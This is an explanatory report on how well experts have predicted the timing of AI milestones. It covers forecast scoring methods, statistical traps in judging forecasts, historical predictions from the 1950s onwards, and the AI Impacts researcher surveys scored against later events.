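# How Accurately Experts Predict the Distance to AI Research Milestones

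## What it means to forecast a distance, and how forecasts are scored

Journalists, governments and investors often ask researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) how long it will be until a machine can do something that no machine does yet, such as prove an important new theorem, drive a car anywhere a person can, or do every job as well as people do. The answers influence policy, investment and the plans of AI laboratories. A milestone is a stated achievement whose arrival someone can date, and a forecast of its distance is a claim about how many years away it is. Such forecasts come from surveys of researchers, contests, bets, and panels that include both subject experts and superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments). Some of the forecast dates have now passed, so it is possible to check those forecasts, though this takes more care than comparing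 the predicted date with the actual one.

A forecaster might be asked, for example, how many years it will take AI to win the Putnam mathematics competition, a six-hour exam for undergraduates in North America with a maximum score of 120. The exam is so hard that the median score among the 4,335 students who took it in 2025 was 2, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026).

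A forecast should show how sure the forecaster is, which a single year such as 2040 does not. In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked for the number of years until a task had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023), in a blog post for the think tank Rethink Priorities, lists the middle replies for the Putnam as 15, 35 and 55 years, which means 2031, 2051 and 2071. A forecaster's 50% date is their median forecast, meaning they think the task is as likely to become feasible before that date as after it. The median for a group is the middle answer, so the 35 here is a median of medians. The survey also asked for the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

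Either format gives a few points on a curve that rises from 0% towards 100% over time, and an analyst has to fill in the rest to get the chance at any other date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers a later round of the survey, fits a gamma distribution (a lopsided hump that starts at zero and trails off to the right) to each respondent's three points, then averages the curves. Levermore rounded down to the nearest stated chance. Suppose someone gives 10% at three years and 50% at ten. At five and a half years, a straight line between the two points gives 24%, while rounding down gives 10%. If the milestone has arrived by then, rounding down makes the forecaster look more mistaken than she was.

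### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose four milestones arrive after 2, 4, 8 and 16 years, and Ann's median forecasts were 4, 8, 16 and 32 years. She put the milestones in the right order but predicted that each would take twice as long as it did. She therefore underestimated progress, or equivalently, overestimated the remaining distance. If her medians had been 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, she would have overestimated progress.

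Ben said 16, 8, 4 and 2 years. His average was exactly right, but he had the milestones in reverse order, so anyone who used his list to decide which field to prepare for first would have chosen the last one. Carla said 3, 5, 7 and 15 years, all within a year of the correct dates, but she was overconfident. She claimed to be 90% sure that each milestone would come within six months of her date, and none did.

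An average error in years would reveal Ann's mistake but not Ben's or Carla's. Levermore's post tests separately for a general lean toward early or late dates and for a wrong order. To test for a lean, he multiplies or divides every forecast date by 1.2 or 1.5 and scores the set again. If the shifted dates score better, the originals leaned early or late. To test the order, he randomly reassigns the dates among the milestones. If the shuffled forecasts score as well as the real ones, the forecasters had no useful idea of what would come first. Levermore shuffled only once, and a single shuffle can score well by chance, so a careful version would repeat it a few thousand times.

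### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

A milestone with a deadline becomes a yes-or-no question. Resolving the question means settling it by checking what happened. Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, requires everyone to know beforehand which outcomes will count. The table below lists five invented milestones and the chance one forecaster gave each of arriving within five years. The last column uses natural logarithms.

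| Invented milestone | Chance given | Arrived? | Squared gap | Log of the chance given to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program translates novels as well as a professional | 90% | yes | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| A robot folds any basket of laundry | 60% | no | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| A program wins a national bridge title | 50% | yes | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| A program writes a number-one song | 30% | no | 0.09 | −0.36 |
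| A program settles a famous conjecture | 10% | no | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Mean | | | 0.144 | −0.44 |

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen. Five milestones can't show much about calibration, because each probability here was given to only one milestone, which was either reached or not. But the five probabilities add up to 2.4 expected arrivals, and 2 milestones arrived, which is about as close as five questions allow.

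The Brier score is the mean squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, where an arrival counts as 1 and a failure to arrive as 0. For the laundry robot the gap is 0.6 and its square 0.36. The mean over all five is 0.144. Perfect foresight earns 0, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything earns 0.25 whatever happens, so lower is better and 0.25 is the mark to beat. (Some writers add up the squares instead of averaging them.)

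The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The forecaster gave a 40% chance that the laundry robot wouldn't arrive, and it didn't, so that forecast scores log 0.4, or −0.92. Higher scores are better, and a 50% forecast always earns −0.69. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) gives the reasoning behind the rule. If the events are independent, multiplying the probabilities of the outcomes that occurred gives the probability that the forecaster assigned to the full set of outcomes. In the table that is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 11%. Someone who gave every event 50% would have assigned the same set about 3%. Adding the logs ranks forecasters in the same order as multiplying the probabilities.

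The two scores penalize confident errors differently. If the forecast for the laundry robot changes from 60% to 99%, the mean Brier score rises to 0.268, a little worse than coin tossing, while the mean log score falls to −1.17, far worse than coin tossing. At 100%, the mean Brier score rises only slightly more, to 0.272. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the log score is minus infinity for any fully confident forecast that fails, so the mean also drops to minus infinity and no later success can raise it.

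*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the Brier score to 1950 and the log score to 1952. Both have lasted because they reward honesty. They are strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses the term, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. If she believes a milestone has a 30% chance and reports 30%, her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she instead reports 10% to sound cautious or 50% to sound bold, her expected score is 0.25, which is worse.

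Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. A forecaster who gave each of the five milestones a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated, since two of the five arrived, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which two. Her Brier score would be 0.24. A forecaster who gave 80% to the two that arrived and 20% to the three that didn't would be badly calibrated, since his 80% events happened every time, but he would earn a better score of 0.04. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that calibration can penalise useful forecasts in this way. Calibration is best read alongside a score such as the Brier score.

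### Scoring forecasts of a quantity

Many AI forecasts predict a number, such as the best score any system will achieve by next June on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). The forecaster gives a probability distribution over possible scores. For example, she might put 10% of her probability below 40, 50% below 55 and 90% below 75. A true score of 55 would then be at position 0.5 in her distribution, and a true score of 75 would be at position 0.9.

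One position can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, but over many questions a well-calibrated forecaster's positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A well-calibrated distribution gives the truth a 10% chance of landing in its lowest tenth, a 10% chance of landing in the next tenth, and so on, so each tenth should contain about a tenth of the results. Where a higher score means faster progress, a cluster of positions above 0.5 means that the forecaster underestimated progress. Clusters at both ends mean that the forecast ranges were too narrow, and a cluster in the middle means that they were too wide.

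Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, used this check on forecasts about AI. Some measures improve as they fall, such as perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. He first flipped the positions for those measures so that a high position always meant a better result. He then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of positions below a given point and the share that should be below it.

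The test is weak on small sets. With ten questions, the gap must exceed about 0.41 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Positions of 0.20, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 have a largest gap of only 0.35, which is not significant even though eight of the ten lie above the median. Pooling questions can also hide errors, because opposite errors cancel. If the results on benchmark questions all fall in the upper half and the results on, say, computer hardware all fall in the lower half, the combined set can look evenly spread.

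The log score also applies to quantities, but the baseline is now a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range. Suppose a benchmark score can be anything from 0 to 100, and a forecaster spreads 60% of her probability evenly between 40 and 60 and the other 40% evenly over the remaining 80 points. She has given each point between 40 and 60 three times its baseline weight, so she scores log 3, or 1.10, if the result falls there. Every other point has half its baseline weight, so otherwise she scores −0.69. An average score above zero means her forecasts were better than the baseline, which uses only the limits of the scale.

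### The early-resolution trap

Suppose each of 100 milestones has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10, and the forecaster states exactly these numbers. Her forecasts are perfect. After 5 years, about 10 of the milestones have arrived.

An analyst collects those 10 milestones and compares their dates with the forecaster's median, which was year 10. All of them arrived by year 5, so he concludes that she underestimated progress every time. Looking again at year 10 doesn't help if he still collects only milestones that have arrived, because the 50 or so that have arrived by then all came before her median.

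The yes-or-no version of the question has the same problem. "Will it arrive within 10 years?" can resolve yes in year 3, but it can't resolve no until year 10. After 5 years, every resolved question has resolved yes, so events she gave a 50% chance seem to happen 100% of the time.

A fair way to score forecasts is to choose a date and score every question at that date, including those whose milestone has not arrived. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of arriving by year 5, and 10 arrived. Her Brier score on those 10 alone is a poor 0.81. On all 100 it is (10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01) ÷ 100 = 0.09, which is the expected score for a perfect forecaster when each milestone has a 10% chance.

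Judging the forecaster only by the milestones that have arrived can also hide real mistakes. Suppose she had given each milestone a 30% chance of arriving by year 5, with a median of year 8. All 10 arrivals would still come before her median, so she would still look too cautious. But she would have expected 30 arrivals by year 5 when only 10 came, so she would have badly overestimated progress.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) works out the general case by simulating 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew the true chance of each. When the resolved questions were checked at ten successive moments, the forecasts appeared too low at every moment except the last, when all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann also gives a real example. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, and in 2019 an earthquake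 of magnitude 7.1 struck an area to which it had given less than a 10% chance of a quake above 6.7. The forecasts for areas that have had no such quake can't be counted as correct until 2038, so the forecasts as a whole may seem worse now than they are.

A few such cases can distort a record. Lehmann examined 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, only 35 of which had deadlines still in the future. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events, for the same forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. He recommends dropping every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if its answer is known. He argues that collecting a full curve over time is better still, because an analyst can then read off the chance for any date and score every question at that date. Charles Dillon did something close to this in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021). He took all the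 questions that asked for a date, resolved or not, and worked out how many of them the forecasters would have expected to resolve by the day he looked.

Sorting questions by how soon the event came also biases the sample. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) cautions that the quick group will contain the surprisingly early events and the slow group the surprisingly late ones, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look wrong in both. Lehmann notes that because forecasters receive their points sooner when an event comes early, an impatient forecaster may shade her probabilities towards earlier dates. Filtering the questions would not remove this bias, because it is in the forecasts themselves.

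### Milestones that move together

AI milestones are related, but most tests of a forecasting record assume that the questions are independent, like separate coin tosses. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, brought advances in translation, essay writing and programming together. Dillon cautions that this affects his own calculations, because faster progress would help many open questions resolve yes at once, and a slowdown would hold many of them back.

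The effect can be large. Suppose that 30 milestones all depend partly on one breakthrough, which has a 50% chance of coming in time. Each milestone has an 80% chance of being reached if the breakthrough comes and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Every milestone then has a 50% chance overall, so a forecaster who says 50% for each is exactly right. But the number of milestones reached will usually be around 24 or around 6, and rarely near the expected 15.

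Suppose 24 of the 30 milestones arrive. If the questions were independent, the chance of 24 or more arrivals would be about 1 in 1,400, so an analyst who assumed independence would conclude that the forecaster had expected far too little progress. In fact her forecasts were right, and so many milestones arrived because the breakthrough came. By a standard statistical formula, a set of correlated questions is worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *n* is the number of questions and *r* is the correlation between any two of them. Here *r* is 0.36, so the 30 milestones are worth 2.6 independent questions, and 300 milestones of the same kind would be worth 2.8. More questions about the same wave of technology therefore add almost no information, while forecasts from different periods, or about fields with different causes of progress, add much more.

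### Feasible, demonstrated, in use

The AI Impacts surveys ask when a task will be feasible, meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than ...". Respondents are to ignore whether any lab would choose to, which keeps corporate priorities out of the forecast but makes it hard to check. A task that nobody is known to have done may still be feasible, because labs may not have tried it or may have done it without announcing it. Levermore counted only public achievements, and he points out that his count of feasible tasks is therefore probably too low. He also allowed an extra year, so a public success six and a half years after the survey could confirm a forecast for five and a half.

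Even a public demonstration can leave room for argument about whether a milestone was reached. Whether AI had "won the Putnam" by the end of 2025, for example, depends on whether the question set a time limit. Axiom, a company that builds theorem-proving software, received the 2025 problems from an official proctor as the exam began. According to the company's own account, *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), its program solved all 12 problems, but only 8 within the exam time. At ten points a problem, that makes 80 points, while the best student scored 110. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives another AI system 86% on the same exam, enough for a place among the top three people but not for first. The number of attempts matters too. *LEAP* (2026), a paper on a proof-writing system of that name, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the 12 in 128 tries when asked directly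 for machine-checkable proofs, while several systems built to search for a proof and verify it step by step solved them all.

AI capabilities come into wide use after they first exist, sometimes much later. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. When American factories adopted electricity, sector-wide productivity gains followed two to four decades later. Software can spread faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so the delay for electricity may be a poor guide to the delay for AI. But some delay is likely, and some people forecast when a capability will exist while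 others forecast when its effects will appear. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

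## Predictions by individual researchers from the 1950s to 2015

In the late 1950s, about 15 years before the earliest known survey of researchers, the founders of AI began predicting when the field would reach particular milestones. Most of the dates they gave have passed, and people who distrust today's forecasts often cite these early predictions.

Histories of the field usually start with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten people to work on making machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems by the end of the summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong,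 Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the proposal among its five case studies, but the prediction can't be scored because the proposers didn't say what would count as significant.

The four researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI wrote that computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the four, went further and said that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A Samsung phone from 2015 does arithmetic about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. John McCarthy, another of the four, said in 2006 that the workshop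 had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than they had thought.

### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America. He had written it with Allen Newell, and the two had recently helped to build a program that found proofs in logic. The published text, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, contains four predictions for the next ten years:

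1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about computer programs.

Chess is the easiest to check. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in May 1997, which was 39 and a half years after the speech. The prediction was therefore about 29 and a half years out, and the real distance was four times the stated one. Ten years was also an outer limit, so whatever date Simon and Newell thought most likely was presumably earlier still. (Strictly, Deep Blue won a match and never held the title.)

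Many early researchers cared about chess because they thought a machine that played it brilliantly would have captured the core of human thought. Muehlhauser suggests that this belief made them more optimistic about AI in general. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so even a perfect forecast for chess would have been a poor guide to when a generally intelligent machine would arrive.

The other three predictions are harder to settle. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for about 60 years, but people had posed the problem, so the program didn't discover the theorem. Whether the theorem was important enough is a matter of taste. Simon mentioned in the same speech that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge had told him the results were aesthetically interesting. The music prediction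 had nearly come true before he made it if we read it leniently, but a strict reading would require someone to decide which critics count.

Whether the psychology prediction came true depends on its exact wording. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a blog post with long extracts from the speech, ends the prediction at "qualitative statements", a condition that almost any theory written in words would meet. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, give the full sentence, which requires the statements to be about the characteristics of computer programs. By that standard the prediction failed. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was about as receptive to the idea as any laboratory, yet as late as 1969 it was running no simulations of thinking. In 1965–66 its computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week,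 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists widely adopted the view of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s.

The mathematician Richard Bellman complained in 1958 that it was irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words. Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what people mean when they use the words about humans. Their larger claim, that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future", therefore still had no test or date.

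Simon never withdrew the four predictions. In an e-mail exchange a year after Deep Blue's win (Rapaport and Simon 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He may have meant that they got the direction of events right, which is defensible, but he had also set a deadline in the speech.

### Dates for a machine as able as a person

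Several researchers of the period predicted when general machine intelligence would arrive. The table lists the main predictions that Muehlhauser traced to their original texts.

| Year | Forecaster | Claim | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | I. J. Good, mathematician | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines capable of "any work that a man can do" within 20 years | 1980 |
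| 1961 | Marvin Minsky | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime | 2016, when Minsky died |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines that redesign themselves and set off explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1992 to 1997 |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | A machine far better than anyone at every intellectual activity | 1984 to 2004 |

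All six predictions were too early, though Minsky's in 1961 said only "may" and so was not clearly wrong. Good is the most interesting of the three researchers because he kept giving numbers. His central date was 20 years away in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970, so by his estimates the goal got no closer over 11 years. His 1959 estimate assumed that the goal would be reached within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

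Simon's sentence is probably the most quoted of the six. Writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book, which moves the deadline to 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face service. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people could keep jobs that machines were able to do, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. The passage therefore qualifies Simon's prediction about employment but not his prediction about machines' technical ability, which was wrong.

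An even more famous quotation should probably be dropped. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Brad Darrach, who wrote the article, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky later said that his view at the time was closer to McCarthy's joke that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. But Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was.

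### What their colleagues expected

Other scientists of the same standing were much more doubtful. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and signed the Dartmouth proposal, argued in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer from any existing one. In 1963 he wrote that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came, but he expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years in programs that search by rules of thumb. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, debated McCarthy and Minsky in 1961. When Minsky offered to bet on what the IBM 704 would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

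The best evidence on ordinary opinion is a poll that Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published in 1973. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the results:

| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of replies | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
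| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Almost three-quarters of these people thought the job would take more than 20 years. If the replies in the middle group were spread evenly, the median answer was about 42 years, or 2014. The optimists in the top row were clearly wrong. Few people would say that machines had reached adult human intelligence by 2022 either, so the largest group may still be right.

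The poll also shows how selective quotation can mislead. About 18 of the 67 respondents expected success by 1992. A writer looking for an embarrassing prediction in 1993 could have quoted any of those 18 and left out the other 49, and readers would have concluded that AI researchers always predict success too early. Simon's and Minsky's predictions became famous through much the same kind of selection.

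Comparing the famous predictions with Michie's survey isn't quite fair to sceptics or optimists, because the dates differ. Most of the famous predictions come from 1957 to 1967, but Michie's respondents answered in 1972, when some of the disappointment had set in. Nobody polled the field in 1960, when it may have been more hopeful.

Muehlhauser concludes that the early overconfidence was real but that people exaggerate how widespread it was. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Even then, most AI publications gave no view on how soon human-level machines would come, and he suspects that doubters had less reason to write down their doubts. He admits that he is judging in hindsight, but he guesses that if he had spent under 15 hours studying the field in those years, mostly talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed the hype. With more than 40 hours,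 he thinks his views would have been closer to Shannon's and Pierce's, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI methods that Muehlhauser considers largely correct.

These failures had made most researchers wary of predicting dates by the mid-1970s. Muehlhauser interprets the next boom, in the early 1980s, as mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow job. Companies hoped to make money from them, and few people saw them as a step towards general intelligence. AI researchers themselves came up with the phrase "AI winter" for a collapse in funding after inflated promises, and they were warning one another about it on a panel in 1984.

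### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature for every AI prediction they could find. They collected 257, dating from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed these 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

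Stuart Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the stated year if the forecaster gave one with a 50% chance, and the median reply for a poll. Michie's poll of 67 computer scientists therefore counts the same as one person's prediction. Where a forecaster had dated only a partial AI or only a superintelligence, Armstrong used that date without adjusting it, reasoning that there were few such predictions and about as many of one kind as the other.

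These rules are reasonable, but they show how little the forecasters agreed on what they were predicting. Simon was writing about work, Minsky about "compartments of intellect" and Good about a machine that outdoes everyone at everything. A machine might meet one of these descriptions decades before another, and no forecaster had agreed with his critics on a test beforehand.

Armstrong and Sotala reported four findings.

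Expert predictions were often 50 years apart. In each such pair, at least one prediction must be wrong by 25 years or more.

**Many people predicted that human-level AI was about 20 years away.** Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put it between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 labelled as non-expert.

The spread of predicted waiting times was almost the same for experts and non-experts, and much the same for the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed.

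**Forecasters didn't tend to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives.** The Maes–Garreau law holds that they do, because they hope AI will come just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after, about 9 would have fallen in that window by chance, so 12 is not unusual. The test doesn't rule out a weaker tendency to choose dates that forecasters could hope to live to see.

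The finding about experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts and had been using the public dataset for other work, noticed that it had no column separating experts from non-experts (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 2016). The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each prediction was reached, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. It seems to have meant either an expert giving an opinion without further reasons or a non-expert relying on experts. An expert who offered a model or an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and I. J. Good all appeared in both groups. Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, was classified under "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

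Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. In the table, "AGI" means people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Group | Predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
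| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions do differ, although Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. People working on general intelligence expected it soonest, and their predictions were closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers. They might have known more, or people who think general intelligence is near might be more likely to work on it. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

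A weaker cluster around 20 years remained after the correction. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander cites a similar claim, "Platt's Law", that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. He suggests that a distance of that kind sounds reasonable to people. If people really give the same distance in every decade, their answers carry little information about AI.

The dataset is too lopsided to prove that forecasters tend to place AI about 20 years away. Muehlhauser examined a trimmed version with 65 forecasts and found that 23 came from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Another 18 came from a circle of futurists who had got to know one another in the 1990s, many of them through the same mailing lists, and 5 came from the earliest AI scientists. Only three dated from 1971 to 1992, all of which extrapolated computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's.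 The contractors who searched for forecasts worked with an institute that one of the futurists had co-founded, so they may have found the people they already knew about. Much of the cluster of forecasts at about 20 years therefore comes from a group of acquaintances around the turn of the century. A 20-year forecast made in 2011 points to 2031, so it hasn't failed.

The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so only predictions that named too early a date could have failed by then. A 1960s prediction of 2150 might be just as wrong, but nobody could have known that yet. This is the reverse of the early-resolution trap, because until a goal is reached, only forecasts that overestimated progress can be marked wrong.

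### When the machine came early

Only milestones that have been reached can show that researchers underestimated progress, and two of these are in board games. In 1989 a French magazine asked Kasparov whether a computer would ever be world chess champion. Two top grandmasters had already lost to programs, but Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said that a machine would always be a tool to help players prepare, according to the translation in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*. He lost to Deep Blue eight years later. By 1990, computer-chess specialists, who knew less about chess than Kasparov but knew how fast the programs were improving, were writing that the champion's defeat was in sight.

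Specialists were also wrong about Go. Go has far more possible positions than chess, and in 2014 the best programs still needed a head start of several stones against a strong professional. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of those programs, told *Wired* that year that a win on equal terms might take ten years, but added that he didn't like making predictions. He had helped develop the search method that DeepMind's program AlphaGo later combined with neural networks. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015. DeepMind wrote in *Nature* that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

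Coulom predicted that Go would take ten years, but it took about 22 months, if the match against Lee counts as the milestone. He overestimated the time by a factor of more than five, while Simon and Newell underestimated the time for chess by a factor of four.

Neither forecast included a probability, so judging how wrong it was requires assuming one. Suppose that a breakthrough is equally likely in every year until it happens. If Coulom meant a 50% chance within ten years, he implied a 12% chance of a win within 22 months, so AlphaGo's win was a surprise but didn't make his forecast a serious error. If Simon and Newell meant a 50% chance within ten years, they implied about a 6% chance that chess would take at least 39 and a half years. If they were 90% sure, as the phrase "will be" suggests, that chance was about 1 in 9,000.

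Old forecasts normally don't include probabilities. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists this among the main reasons it is so hard to learn from past forecasting exercises, along with claims too vague to judge and the lack of a baseline for comparison. Numbers in a forecast can also be misread. In 1950, Turing forecast that by the year 2000 a machine would fool 30% of judges in his test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. His forecast is often summarised as a 30% pass rate, but he didn't say how likely he thought it was that any machine would fool that many judges.

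## Surveys of AI researchers: milestone forecasts checked against events

Most early forecasters gave a date without a probability. AI Impacts has collected both since 2016, in four rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Respondents forecast when AI will manage dozens of narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and when it will match people at everything. Many of the dates they gave for the narrow tasks have passed.

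### Who answered

| Round | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | 352 |
| Mid-2022 | 738 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 |

These counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which introduces the latest round. The group published that round's results in September 2026, when the newest answers were already 21 months old.

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. For the 2024 round, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers with a 2023 paper at one of five large conferences or in one journal, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. About one in ten replied, and removing those invited by mistake left the 1,580. The survey probably under-represents staff at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies publish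 less and less at such venues. These staff are also the most likely to know what an unreleased system can do.

The list of narrow tasks grew from 32 in 2016 to 39 in 2023, as Pillay (2024) reported in *TIME*. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of the two earlier rounds, so readers can compare what researchers expected of the same task in different years.

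### The 2016 forecasts after six and a half years

In February 2023, Levermore scored all 32 tasks from the 2016 round. He allowed an extra year for results to become public, so he was testing what the researchers had expected within five and a half years. He judged that AI had managed 10 of the tasks by then and not the other 22.

To estimate how many arrivals the researchers had expected, he grouped the tasks by the chance they had given each one. Four tasks had less than 10%, 20 had between 10% and 49%, seven had between 50% and 89%, and one had 90%. Those bands imply an expected total of between 6 and 17, and his best estimate was about 9. Ten tasks had arrived, so the researchers came very close on the total. Eight tasks had median dates inside the five and a half years, and four of them had arrived, along with six of the other 24.

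The middle column below gives his Brier scores. The right-hand column gives scores recalculated for this report from his table of forecasts. The recalculation uses straight lines between the stated points instead of his rounding, with probabilities starting at zero at the time of the survey and staying at 90% after the last point.

| Dates used | Levermore's score | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
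| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

(Levermore's own summary gives 0.26 for the first row, but his detailed results give 0.27.)

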